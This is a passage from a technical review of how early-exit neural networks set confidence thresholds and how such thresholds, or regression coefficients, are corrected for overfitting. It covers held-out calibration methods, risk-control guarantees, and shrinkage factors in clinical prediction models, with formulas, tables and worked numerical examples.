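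Suppose a system is scored the way the framework does it, as *w* times its percentage saving minus (1 − *w*) times the accuracy it loses in points. Of the three factors on CIFAR-10, a factor of 1 scores best when *w* is below about 0.21, 2/3 when *w* is between about 0.21 and 0.38, and 1/2 when *w* is higher. With the speech test's weight of 0.9, the system that lost 21 points would have the best score by a wide margin.

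But a user who wants larger savings can already ask for them by changing *w*. A correction factor should adapt the thresholds to new data at the user's chosen weight. On CIFAR-10, lowering the factor instead had much the same effect as choosing a larger weight for savings. The preprint doesn't give the weights for the CIFAR tests, so it's hard to tell which system came closest to what the search was meant to achieve.

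A better argument for the fallback is that it leaves all the labelled data for training. Before conversion, the networks used for the fallback were more accurate than the ones trained with 20% held out:

| | Network for the fallback | Network with 20% held out |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy before conversion | 93.99% | 92.98% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy before conversion | 72.54% | 69.83% |

This difference was large enough to change which finished system was better. On CIFAR-10, the uncorrected system was more accurate than the calibrated one (92.81% against 92.66%) and used fewer operations per image (318 million against 331 million). On CIFAR-100, the system with a factor of 2/3 was 2 percentage points more accurate than the calibrated one and used fewer operations. An engineer who already has a good network trained on all the data may therefore do better to keep it than to train a new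 one on less data.

The lead of 0.15 points on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance, since each of the two accuracies has a standard error of about 0.26 points with the standard 10,000 test images. The advantage on CIFAR-100 is more convincing, but it may not come entirely from the extra images, because the public networks could also have had a better training recipe. On CIFAR-10, the comparison favours the uncorrected training thresholds.

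### The explanation for the lost accuracy

Sponner and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to thresholds that the correction factor pushed below the lower boundary of the search range. They had designed the software for small networks and few classes, and they argue that this made it a poor fit for ResNet-152 and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

The preprint doesn't list the 13 thresholds, but a simplified illustration shows values from 0.6 to 0.9. The factors would change those values as follows:

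| Threshold found | Multiplied by 2/3 | Multiplied by 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

If the real range was similar, a factor of 1/2 would put every threshold in the table below 0.6, and a factor of 2/3 would put all but the highest below it. The losses on CIFAR-10 also grew as the factor fell. The explanation is therefore plausible, but it describes the effect of the correction itself. Keeping the corrected thresholds inside the range would have protected accuracy, but a threshold already at the bottom of the range would not have moved.

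The number of classes doesn't explain the largest losses, which occurred on CIFAR-10. That dataset has ten classes, about as many as the eleven in the speech task the software was designed for. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell by at most 0.69 points.

The boundary may have caused a different problem on CIFAR-100, where confidence is often spread over more classes. A threshold of 0.6 could be too strict for most images, which would explain why only 0.33% of them exited early in the calibrated system. A factor below 1 can lower the thresholds to values that the search could not try. The factor of 2/3 may therefore have done well because the search range was too narrow. If so, searching a wider range on the calibration set might have worked just as well.

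Two tests on small devices show how important the boundary could be. In both, the search used held-out data and chose a threshold of 0.6, the lowest value in the illustration. The accuracy of one network, which recognised speech commands, fell from 99.33% to 84.45%, although the preprint's table gives the loss as 12.96 points instead of 14.88. The other network classified heartbeats, and every test example left at its first exit. When the weights strongly favour savings, the search tends to choose low thresholds. The boundary then provides much of the protection for accuracy, and multiplying the thresholds by 2/3 or 1/2 removes that protection.

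### Other differences between the systems

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction factor, because the calibrated systems also started from different networks, which were trained on fewer images, and were found by a different search. When a calibration set is available, the software tests each exit on it after one pass of training and drops the exit if it looks unpromising. This cut the search time on CIFAR-10 from 504 minutes to 270, and it may have led to different exits.

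Without a calibration set, the software estimates each exit's accuracy on the training images and uses those estimates to place the exits. A correction factor adjusts the thresholds afterwards, but it can't move an exit that seemed accurate only because the network was trained on those images. This may partly explain why the fallback selected such late exits on CIFAR-100.

Further training may also have affected the results. The software can train the original network and its exits together for one more pass, then search for thresholds again. Sponner and colleagues mention applying such a pass. In the calibrated CIFAR-100 system, only 0.33% of images exited early, yet accuracy rose by 0.65 percentage points. Early exits alone could have raised it by at most 0.33 points, even if every one had corrected a mistake. The extra training probably explains the rest, so the changes in accuracy don't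 reflect the thresholds alone.

All the tests of the factor used one network design and two similar image datasets, and the preprint reports no repeated runs. The losses of 8 and 21 points on CIFAR-10 are too large to be sampling error in the test set. Small differences, such as the 0.07 points on CIFAR-100, could come from sampling error or a different random start.

The preprint also leaves out the numbers that would show whether the thresholds needed correcting. It doesn't give the thresholds for ResNet-152, the distribution of confidences on training and test images, or the share of images that the search predicted would exit early. If the search predicted 50% and only 37% exited, for example, a lower threshold would restore the planned saving. If it predicted 30%, the same correction would widen the gap between the predicted and actual shares.

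Sponner and colleagues also don't give a method for choosing the factor or explain why they tried 2/3 and 1/2. Neither value comes from a measurement of the confidence gap. A user with labelled unseen images for tuning the factor could use them to choose the thresholds directly. A fairer test would use the same network and exits throughout, choose thresholds on both training and held-out images, and try factors above and below 1.

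### Later versions and software

Sponner and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in conference proceedings in 2025. In its abstract, they no longer mention CIFAR-10 and focus on speech and heartbeats. They report a 65.95% reduction in delay for the speech task, whereas in the preprint they reported a 34.37% increase in average delay. They don't explain the change there, and it could reflect new measurements or a different baseline. The 78.3% saving in operations for heartbeat classification matches the preprint.

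The group later built its early-exit method into a larger software framework that can also shrink a network by removing layers or making them narrower (Sponner, Servadei and colleagues, 2024, *PEAX*). They tested it on speech commands and on detecting heart attacks from electrical recordings of the heart. The framework takes separate training, validation and test sets, and the paper doesn't mention a correction factor.

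Sponner and colleagues tested early exits without a correction factor. On the speech command task, a network with half the usual width and confidence-based exits used 74.6% fewer operations than the original and stayed within 1.8 points of its accuracy, though part of that saving came from the narrower layers. On the heart attack task, adding confidence-based exits to a narrower network brought no significant improvement, probably because the early classifier was neither accurate nor confident enough. The group published its framework's code on GitHub, which could make it easier for others to test correction factors on the small networks the method was designed for.

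Sponner's doctoral thesis, "Adaptive Techniques for Efficient Embedded Deep Learning", may contain further tests. TU Dresden's notice of its defence on 8 December 2025, *Verteidigung der Dissertation von Herrn Dipl.-Ing. Max Sponner* (2025), gives the title but doesn't describe the experiments.

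## Experiments on early-exit thresholds set with held-out data

Sponner and colleagues multiplied the threshold at every exit by the same number. Other researchers kept labelled examples out of training and used them to find the threshold each exit needs. A single factor would have to reproduce those thresholds.

### Measured accuracy in place of confidence

*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues, 2024) presents Performance Control Early Exiting, a method that lets the engineer set a target accuracy instead of a confidence threshold. After training, the researchers run held-out images through the network and, at each exit, sort them into 50 groups by confidence. A table for each exit records the share of correct predictions in each group. When a new image reaches an exit, the system looks up the accuracy of the group that matches the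 image's confidence, and stops if that accuracy is at least the target. All the exits share one target.

If accuracy rises steadily with confidence, this amounts to giving each exit its own confidence threshold, set where held-out accuracy reaches the target. The tables avoid a search through combinations of thresholds, which would number 100 million with ten candidates at each of eight exits.

Mofakhami and colleagues held out 10% of the training images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4% for ImageNet. This gave them 5,000 images for each CIFAR dataset, or 100 per group on average, though some groups had very few. In a second version of the method, they first replaced each image's result (right or wrong) with the average over the 150 images closest to it in confidence. Even that average has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points when accuracy is near 75%.

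Most of their tests used MSDNet, a convolutional network designed for early exits. On CIFAR-100, with a target of 73%, the smoothed version reached 73.97% and used 3.02 of the network's 8 layers on average. A plain confidence threshold of 0.73 reached 72.72% with 2.43 layers, so it just missed the target. On CIFAR-10, both methods overshot low targets by a long way:

| Target, or confidence threshold | Accuracy with tables | Operations (millions) | Accuracy with plain confidence | Operations (millions) |
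|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 92.31% | 11.9 | 91.69% | 9.2 |
| 0.85 | 93.11% | 17.0 | 92.55% | 11.7 |
| 0.93 | 93.75% | 25.3 | 93.20% | 16.4 |

Accuracy with the tables exceeds the target because the target applies to the least accurate group of predictions allowed to exit early, not to the average. In the earlier invented example, new predictions with a confidence of 0.85 were right 80% of the time, but accuracy across all predictions with a confidence of 0.85 or higher was 91.3%. Overall accuracy can still fall below the target, because images that never qualify for an early exit go to the last classifier, which must answer even if it is inaccurate on them.

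The tables also didn't give higher accuracy here for the same computation. A plain threshold of 0.93 did about as well as the tables with a target of 0.85, and used slightly fewer operations. The tables do give the engineer a setting with a clearer meaning. On ImageNet, plain confidence met the targets too. With a setting of 0.74, it reached 75.08% accuracy using 2.82 layers, while the tables reached 74.39% using 2.56.

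### Errors that change from exit to exit

Mofakhami and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) at each exit, which is more informative about whether a single correction factor can compensate. ECE rose from 0.062 at the first exit to 0.139 at the eighth for MSDNet on CIFAR-100, and from 0.051 at the first exit to 0.299 at the twelfth for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy hardly changed after the fifth exit, but ECE kept growing.

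A pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet was underconfident at its early exits and overconfident after the ninth. No single multiplier can make its confidences match its accuracy, because they would have to rise at some exits and fall at others.

This doesn't prove that a correction factor for training-set thresholds would also have to change direction. That factor depends on how each exit behaves on the training images, which Mofakhami and colleagues didn't report. Suppose a weak early exit makes many mistakes even on training images, so its threshold is 0.7 when set on those images and 0.8 when set on new ones. A late exit that fits the training images almost perfectly might have thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95. The correction factors would then be 1.14 and 1.9, which are both above 1 but differ in size.

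### Miscalibrated networks that work just as well

Calibration error at an exit may do no harm at all if the engineer can reset the threshold. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration*, showed this by deliberately spoiling the confidences of a calibrated MSDNet. With *C* classes, they replaced each confidence *c* by

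$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{C} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\left(\frac{c - 1/C}{1 - 1/C}\right)^{\alpha},$$

using an α of 10 to make the network underconfident and 0.1 to make it overconfident. (They also mixed in 5% of the original confidence to avoid rounding problems.) With 100 classes, a confidence of 0.9 falls to about 0.38 or rises to about 0.985. The order of the images stays the same.

For each computing budget, they then chose new thresholds so that a fixed share of validation images would stop at each exit. The spoiled networks had far worse ECE, but all three networks had almost the same accuracy at every budget. This confirms that the ranking argument for a single classifier also holds for a chain of exits.

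The result depends on resetting the thresholds. With the old threshold of 0.9, the underconfident network would have stopped only for images whose original confidence was about 0.99 or more. Although the distortion is orderly, multiplying every threshold by the same factor couldn't have corrected for it. A threshold of 0.6 has to become 0.045 (a factor of 0.07), one of 0.9 has to become 0.38 (a factor of 0.42), and one of 0.99 has to become 0.91 (a factor of 0.92).

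In another experiment, Kubaty and colleagues multiplied every exit's temperature by 3 or by 0.3. The overconfident network had a much higher ECE than the calibrated one but was slightly more accurate for the same amount of computation. Unlike the first distortion, this one can change the order of the images, and in this experiment the new order happened to be better.

### Whether more computation would help

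In an early-exit network, the best order also depends on the later exits. Suppose the first exit misclassifies two images, both with a confidence of 0.4. A later exit would get the first image right, but every exit would get the second one wrong. The first image should continue, while the second might as well stop at once, since more computation won't correct it. But a confidence threshold will either stop both images or let both continue, because their confidence is the same.

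The later version of the same work, *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (ICML 2026), builds a correction around this idea. For each held-out image, the researchers label each exit 1 if it is right, or if it and all later exits are wrong, and 0 otherwise. They then train a small network for each exit, with 128 hidden units, to predict this label on the held-out images, a task they call early-exit failure prediction. The network's output replaces confidence.

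They compared it with the uncorrected network and with temperature scaling at each exit, again choosing thresholds on validation data. The table gives accuracy when the system may use a quarter or half of the full network's computation:

| Network and images | Computation | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Correction network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | 25% | 71.38% | 71.92% | 73.27% |
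| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 75.01% | 75.30% | 75.66% |
| ResNet-34, Tiny-ImageNet | 25% | 48.20% | 48.91% | 50.67% |
| ResNet-34, Tiny-ImageNet | 50% | 62.44% | 62.98% | 64.06% |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet | 25% | 39.67% | 39.40% | 40.18% |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet | 50% | 71.03% | 72.04% | 72.45% |

Temperature scaling helped a little in most cases, so calibration seems insufficient rather than harmful. The correction network did better than temperature scaling every time, although it left MSDNet with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15, compared with 0.02 after temperature scaling. The extra parameters don't explain the improvement, because when Kubaty and colleagues trained the same small network to predict only whether the exit's prediction was correct, it was well calibrated but the resulting systems were less accurate.

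This correction would be hard to learn from the training set. If the later exits classify nearly all the training images correctly, almost none are hopeless, and the small network would learn that continuing is nearly always worthwhile. A correction factor has a more basic limitation, because it moves the threshold for both images in the example together.

### The inputs that reach later exits

So far, each exit's table or threshold came from the whole held-out set, but a later exit receives only the inputs that earlier exits passed on. Aperstein and Apartsin (2025), in *CalexNet*, measured how much these inputs differ from the full set. They added three exits to a frozen ResNet-18 that sorted CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad classes. At one setting, 3,711 of 10,000 images stopped at the first exit, 2,297 at the second and 3,344 at the third, which left 648 for the final classifier. The mix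 of classes also changed. The three most common classes made up 15% of the full set, 24% of the images that reached the third exit and 32% of those that reached the final classifier.

A threshold set on the whole population is therefore too lenient for a later exit. Suppose the second exit's confidence is above the threshold on 1,000 held-out images, and it classifies 900 of them correctly. If 600 of those images would already have stopped at the first exit, and the second exit is right on 590 of them, it is right on only 310 of the 400 that reach it. Its accuracy on those 400 images is 77.5%, compared with 90% on all 1,000.

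CalexNet sets thresholds one exit at a time, using only the validation images that have not left at an earlier exit. For each class, it chooses the lowest threshold at which the exit's predictions of that class are right nearly as often as the original network's. During training, it gives less weight to images that earlier exits are confident about. It also uses distillation, which trains the exits to reproduce the original network's full set of probabilities instead of only its top class.

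With all three changes, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points when the ResNet-18 system saved 40% of its operations, compared with 5.9 points without them. For a ResNet-50, the losses were 2.7 and 4.5 points. A further test on the ResNet-18 separated distillation from the two changes that match each exit to its inputs. These are the points of accuracy lost:

| Operations saved | None of the changes | Matching only | Distillation only | All three |
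|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.1 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 60% | 16.6 | 18.0 | 12.6 | 12.4 |

Most of the improvement came from distillation. Matching made the results slightly worse by itself and slightly better when combined with distillation. Only the results in the last column came from repeated runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 2.1 points, so the effect of matching could be chance. Aperstein and Apartsin also switched the training weights and the thresholds on or off together, so the test can't isolate the effect of the thresholds.

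Aperstein and Apartsin tried eight settings of each system and compared accuracy at equal savings. This comparison would probably miss much of the value of setting thresholds with held-out data. If a threshold is too lenient, more images exit early, and the system moves to another point on its curve of accuracy against savings. An engineer who has picked one target needs to know how far the system ends up from it, and comparing curves doesn't show this.

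A correction factor below 1 lowers the thresholds at both the first and second exits. More images then leave at the first exit, and those that remain are harder to classify, so the second exit may need a higher threshold than it had before the correction.

### One number for the whole network

These results are bad for the idea that one factor can put every exit's threshold in the right place. It could still meet a single target for the system as a whole. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, do something similar with one confidence threshold shared by all exits. They define the risk as the early-exit system's average loss minus the full network's, and take the lowest threshold that satisfies

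$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where *n* is the number of held-out examples, R̂ the risk measured on them, *B* the largest possible loss and ε the limit. With 100 examples, a largest loss of 1 and a limit of 5%, the measured risk has to be at most 4.05%. The true risk then stays within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, provided that later exits are more accurate on average. In their experiments, the guarantees held with only about 100 examples.

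The held-out examples don't need labels if Jazbec and colleagues set the threshold to limit how often the early answer differs from the full network's. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of examples on which the two differ, because early exiting can only make a right answer wrong by changing it.

A single correction factor could work in the same way. A low enough factor stops every input at the first exit and a high enough one stops none early, so a factor in between should give roughly the intended loss. But finding it takes held-out inputs, and the resulting system may waste computation, with some exits too strict and others too lenient. An engineer who wants to limit the error at each exit needs separate thresholds, which *SAFE-KD* (2026) calibrates one by one on held-out data.

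*DART* (Patne, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) does multiply thresholds, but with a separate coefficient for each exit. The system adjusts these coefficients based on its recent performance. It also adjusts them by class, raising a class's coefficient when accuracy on that class is below target. Because it has no true labels once deployed, it treats its own confident predictions as correct, so it could easily miss confident mistakes. It also adds up to 0.3 to the threshold for images that look complex. CIFAR-10 images scored 0.85 out of 1 for complexity on average, which adds about 0.26. For such an image, any threshold above about 0.74 rises to the maximum of 1, so the image can't exit there.

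On CIFAR-10, this system made a ResNet-18 2.25 times as fast and lowered its accuracy from 88.3% to 85.4%. An older early-exit design with fixed thresholds made the network 1.69 times as fast, with 87.7% accuracy. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show whether the coefficients helped.

Updating thresholds during use also helps them keep up with changing inputs. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) adjusts its thresholds without labels for this reason. Mofakhami and colleagues suggest refreshing their accuracy tables with new data. A fixed correction factor would go out of date, as a fixed threshold would.

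### A rule meant to work without validation data

The closest thing to a direct test of training-set thresholds comes from Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?*. Their rule adds a penalty to the measured loss instead of multiplying the threshold. For each candidate threshold τ, they calculate

$$B(\tau) = \hat{L} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2}{n}}\sqrt{H(\tau)} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}},$$

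and choose the threshold with the lowest value. L̂ is the loss on *n* examples, *K* the number of exits, δ the accepted chance that the bound fails and *H* the entropy of the exit depths, in bits. *H* is zero if all inputs stop at the same exit and largest if they spread evenly. The last term is the same for every threshold, so only the first two affect the choice.

Their networks stop when the entropy of the prediction falls below the threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter:

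| Data | Chosen by the rule | Tuned on validation data | Fixed default |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| MRPC (pairs of sentences) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Accuracy with the rule was within 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of accuracy with validation-tuned thresholds. The tuned thresholds were 1.06 to 1.11 times the rule's, a narrow range. However, the fixed default was closer than the rule's threshold to the tuned one in four of the five cases, so these tasks may not have needed much tuning.

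It is also unclear whether the rule used training or held-out examples. Guo, Wu and Yiu list the training set as its input, but they also state that they computed their bounds on a separate tenth of the data. The formula suits held-out data better, because its two penalties are much too small to compensate for using training data. With 40,000 training images, six exits and a δ of 0.05, the penalties total at most 2.1 percentage points, while the generalization gap they measured for MSDNet on CIFAR-100 was 8.3 points.

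If the rule did use held-out examples, none of these experiments tests a threshold chosen on training data. Most of the researchers already had the data for such a test. The ratio of the held-out threshold to the training threshold at each exit would show whether one correction factor could work for all exits.

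## Derivations and simulations of shrinkage factors in regression

Statisticians who build risk models for doctors already compute a correction factor from training data alone. Most of these models are logistic regressions, which multiply each of a patient's characteristics (the predictors) by a coefficient and add the results to a constant (the intercept). The total is the log-odds of an outcome such as death after surgery. Fitting exaggerates the coefficients, so for new patients the high predicted risks tend to be too high and the low ones too low. Statisticians usually correct this by multiplying every coefficient by the same number, called the shrinkage factor, which is normally below 1.

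With two classes, applying a shrinkage factor is nearly the same as temperature scaling. A shrinkage factor of 0.8 corresponds to a temperature of 1.25, apart from a change to the intercept. A temperature fitted on the model's own training data would equal 1 and correct nothing. The shrinkage factor can do better because it uses a theoretical estimate of how much fitting inflates the coefficients.

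### The heuristic factor

The best-known formula comes from a 1990 paper by Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie. In the notation of Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020), in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, slightly simplified, it is

$$S = \frac{\chi^2 - p}{\chi^2}.$$

Here χ² is the model chi-squared, which measures how much the predictors improve the fit. It is twice the difference between the model's log-likelihood on the training data and that of a model that gives every patient the average risk. *p* is the number of predictors, excluding the intercept. It should include every candidate the analyst considered, even those left out of the final model.

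Even useless predictors slightly improve the fit to the training data, because the fit depends on the training labels, which is also what produces Efron's optimism. Each one adds about 1 to χ² on average. If eight predictors give a χ² of 40, probably about 8 of that comes from fitting noise and 32 from real relationships. The shrinkage factor is the share that comes from real relationships, 32/40 or 0.8.

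In an invented example, a model with eight predictors is fitted to data on 200 patients, 60 of whom died. For simplicity, the predictors times their coefficients add up to 0 for each of 100 low-risk patients and to 2.197 for each of 100 high-risk patients. The fitted intercept is −2.197, so the log-odds are −2.197 and 0, which correspond to risks of 10% and 50% respectively.

1. The model's log-likelihood is −101.8. Giving everyone the average risk of 30% has a log-likelihood of −122.2. Twice the difference, before rounding, is a χ² of 40.7.
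2. The shrinkage factor is (40.7 − 8)/40.7, or 0.803.
3. The sum for the high-risk patients shrinks from 2.197 to 1.765, and the sum for the low-risk patients stays at 0.
4. With the old intercept, the risks would now be 10% and 39.4%. Their average is 24.7%, but 30% of the patients died.
5. Raising the intercept to −1.890 restores the average to 30%. The corrected risks are 13.1% and 46.9%.

The correction moves both risks towards the average, but without the last step it would have lowered the high risk too far and left the low risk unchanged. Shrinkage keeps the patients in the same order of risk, so it can't improve the model's ability to distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

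*An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models* gives two conditions for the formula: the predictors should follow a multivariate normal distribution, and the model should separate the outcomes only modestly well.

If we ignore the intercept, a shrinkage factor of 0.8 has the same effect as raising a confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.85, or from 0.9 to 0.94. This is equivalent to multiplying the thresholds by 1.06 and 1.04. These changes are in the right direction for an accuracy target, but they don't help with a coverage target, because shrinkage lowers the confidence on both training patients and new patients.

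### Checking the factor on new patients

Statisticians check a correction by fitting a second logistic regression to new patients, with the first model's log-odds as its only predictor. The coefficient on the log-odds is called the calibration slope. A slope of 0.8 means that the model's log-odds are too spread out and that 0.8 would have been the right shrinkage factor. If the slope is above 1, the log-odds are not spread out enough.

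Van Calster and colleagues give a real case in which the heuristic factor did harm. A model to diagnose ovarian cancer was fitted to data from 754 patients, 191 of whom had a malignant tumour. The researchers considered 52 parameters and kept 12 predictors. On 312 other patients, the uncorrected model had a slope of 1.09, so it was slightly too cautious, although one would expect heavy overfitting after so much selection. The formula gave a factor of 0.89, which would have raised the slope to 1.22. Only 75 of the 312 patients had a malignant tumour, so the slope of 1.09 is uncertain.

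### The bootstrap factor

The bootstrap version replaces the formula with repeated refitting:

1. Draw a sample of the same size as the original data, with replacement, so that some patients appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the model to this sample, repeating any selection of predictors.
3. Use the refitted model to calculate log-odds for every patient in the original data.
4. Fit a logistic regression of the original outcomes on these log-odds, and keep its coefficient.
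5. Repeat the first four steps, typically 200 times or more. The average coefficient is the shrinkage factor.
6. Multiply the original model's coefficients by the factor and re-estimate the intercept.

The coefficient in step 4 is a calibration slope, with the original data used in place of data from new patients. The method assumes that a refitted model is overconfident on the original data by about as much as the original model is on the population. It needs the training data and the complete fitting procedure, whereas the heuristic factor needs only two log-likelihoods and a count.

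*Application of clinical prediction modeling in pediatric neurosurgery* gives a small example, a model that predicts whether children will need another operation on a drain for brain fluid within six months. With sex and age as predictors, the bootstrap shrinkage factor was 0.87, which reduces the coefficient for girls from 1.42 to 1.24. Adding a third predictor lowered the factor to 0.71.

The third predictor also raised the model's C-statistic on the training data from 0.71 to 0.73. (The C-statistic is the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it.) But the C-statistic corrected for optimism fell from 0.67 to 0.66 when the third predictor was added, so the larger model was probably no better on new children.

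### Inflated coefficients in models with many predictors

When the number of predictors is a sizeable fraction of the number of cases, statisticians can calculate how much logistic regression exaggerates its coefficients. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 cases with 800 predictors, or five cases per predictor, which people often consider reasonably safe. As their theory predicted, the fitted coefficients scattered around 1.499 times their true values. A case with true log-odds of 2, a probability of 88%, would typically get log-odds of about 3, or 95%.

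For independent predictors with a variance of 1, the result for each coefficient is approximately

$$\hat\beta_j \approx \alpha\,\beta_j + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,Z,$$

where *n* is the number of cases and *Z* is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The inflation factor α and the noise level σ depend on only two quantities. One is κ, the number of predictors divided by the number of cases. The other is the signal strength γ, the standard deviation of the true log-odds across cases. In the simulation κ was 0.2 and γ² was 5.

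The theory makes several assumptions:

- The outcomes follow a logistic model with the same predictors.
- The predictors are normally distributed.
- The numbers of cases and predictors both grow towards infinity at a fixed ratio, while the signal strength stays constant.
- The fit uses plain maximum likelihood, without regularization.
- A finite solution exists, which rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly.

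The original theory also required independent predictors, but *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) extended it to correlated ones. Experiments suggest that the approximation is also fairly accurate for some predictors that aren't normally distributed.

### Overconfidence in a correctly specified model

Dividing the coefficients by α makes them right on average, but it doesn't calibrate the predictions. Each coefficient still has a random error, and the errors of 800 coefficients add up in every prediction. A formula from Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, gives the accuracy of predictions made with confidence *c*:

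$$\text{accuracy}(c) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\operatorname{logistic}\bigl(a\,\operatorname{logit}(c) + b\,Z\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The logit function turns a probability into log-odds, and the logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability. If θ is the angle between the fitted and true coefficient vectors, then *a* is cos θ times the ratio of the true vector's length to the fitted vector's length, and *b* is sin θ times the true vector's length.

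Sur and Candès report enough to calculate these numbers for 4,000 cases and 800 predictors. The fitted coefficients had a noise level σ of about 4.75, which gives an *a* of about 0.48 and a *b* of about 1.20. Predictions with log-odds of 3, or 95% confidence, would be right only about 76% of the time. Dividing the log-odds by 1.499 lowers the confidence to 88%, still 12 points too high. Matching the accuracy requires multiplying the log-odds by about 0.38, a stronger correction than the factor of 0.67 (1/1.499) that removes the bias from the coefficients.

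Bai and colleagues proved that the model is overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5, even though it has the right form and far too few coefficients to memorise its training data. When there are many more cases than predictors, the overconfidence is roughly proportional to κ, the ratio of predictors to cases, so doubling the number of cases roughly halves it. Under the textbook theory, in which the number of predictors stays fixed as the data grow, overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely.

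The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no regularization, though experiments on real data suggest that the result holds more widely. Overconfidence isn't inevitable, however. When Bai and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a specially constructed one, the fitted model was underconfident at some confidence levels.

### Estimating the correction from the training data

Calculating α requires the signal strength γ, which depends on the unknown true coefficients. Sur and Candès suggested estimating γ by drawing smaller and smaller subsets of the data until a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly. The stronger the signal, the larger the subset at which this happens. The search is slow because it must test for separability repeatedly.

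Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *SLOE*, found a faster way. They rewrote the equations in terms of η, the standard deviation of the *fitted* model's log-odds on new cases. It satisfies

$$\eta^2 = \alpha^2\gamma^2 + \kappa\sigma^2,$$

where the first term is the inflated signal and the second is the accumulated noise. The standard deviation on the training cases would be a biased estimate of η, because the coefficients were fitted to those same cases. Leaving out each case in turn and refitting would remove the bias, but with 4,000 cases it means 4,000 refits.

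SLOE approximates each refit with a formula. Let $\hat z_i$ be the fitted log-odds of training case *i*, $\hat p_i$ the corresponding probability and $y_i$ the label, 0 or 1. The estimated log-odds without that case are

$$\tilde z_i = \hat z_i - \frac{h_i}{1 - \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,h_i}\,(y_i - \hat p_i), \qquad h_i = x_i^\top \Bigl(\sum_j \hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)\,x_j x_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1} x_i.$$

The vector $x_i$ holds the predictors. Cases with unusual predictor values have a large $h_i$ and influence the fit more. The last factor is the label minus the prediction, so the formula moves every prediction away from its label.

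Suppose a case has a label of 1 and log-odds of 2, which is a probability of 0.881. With 800 predictors and 4,000 cases, the product $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)h_i$ averages 0.2, so $h_i$ is about 1.9 if this case is typical. The log-odds fall by 0.28 to 1.72, and the probability falls by 0.033 to 0.848. This drop in probability estimates how much the case's own label raised it.

The variance of these adjusted log-odds is an estimate of η². Solving three equations numerically then gives α and σ from η and κ. The calculation takes about as long as fitting the regression once. Yadlowsky and colleagues proved that the exact leave-one-out version converges to the right value under the assumptions above, and showed in simulations that the approximation is accurate.

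They wanted better confidence intervals, and used the adjusted log-odds only to estimate a variance. For choosing a threshold, the adjusted log-odds may be more useful than α, because they estimate what the model would have predicted for each training case if it hadn't been trained on that case, and the labels are known. An engineer with an ordinary logistic regression could use them to choose a threshold directly, for accuracy or for coverage, without a correction factor.

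### Models with more parameters than examples

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* studies a simplified network of this kind, with a fixed random first layer and a logistic regression on top. In this network, empirical Bayes gave well-calibrated predictions using only the training data.

Empirical Bayes first chooses the regularization strength that makes the observed training labels most probable, averaged over all possible weights. It then averages the predictions of many sets of weights, counting each set in proportion to how well it fits the labels and the regularization. An ordinary classifier uses only the best-fitting set, so it is more confident than the average where the plausible sets disagree.

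The Laplace approximation, a common shortcut, treats each input's log-odds as normally distributed around the ordinary prediction. Suppose two inputs both have log-odds of 3, or 95% confidence, but the variance is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. Averaging over this uncertainty gives confidences of about 93% and 87%. A shrinkage factor would give both inputs the same correction.

Empirical Bayes made more classification errors than the best-regularized ordinary classifier in this study, and the exact averaging takes a lot of computation in large models. The result also assumes normally distributed inputs and labels from a noisy logistic model, but it shows that having more parameters than examples does not in itself rule out a correction based on training data.

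### How shrinkage performs in small samples

Clinical researchers have tested shrinkage factors far more thoroughly than anyone has tested correction factors for thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 60 scenarios that varied in the number and strength of the predictors, the correlation between them, the share of patients with the outcome and the amount of data. In each scenario they drew 1,000 training sets, fitted models with and without shrinkage, and measured each model's calibration slope on a million new patients.

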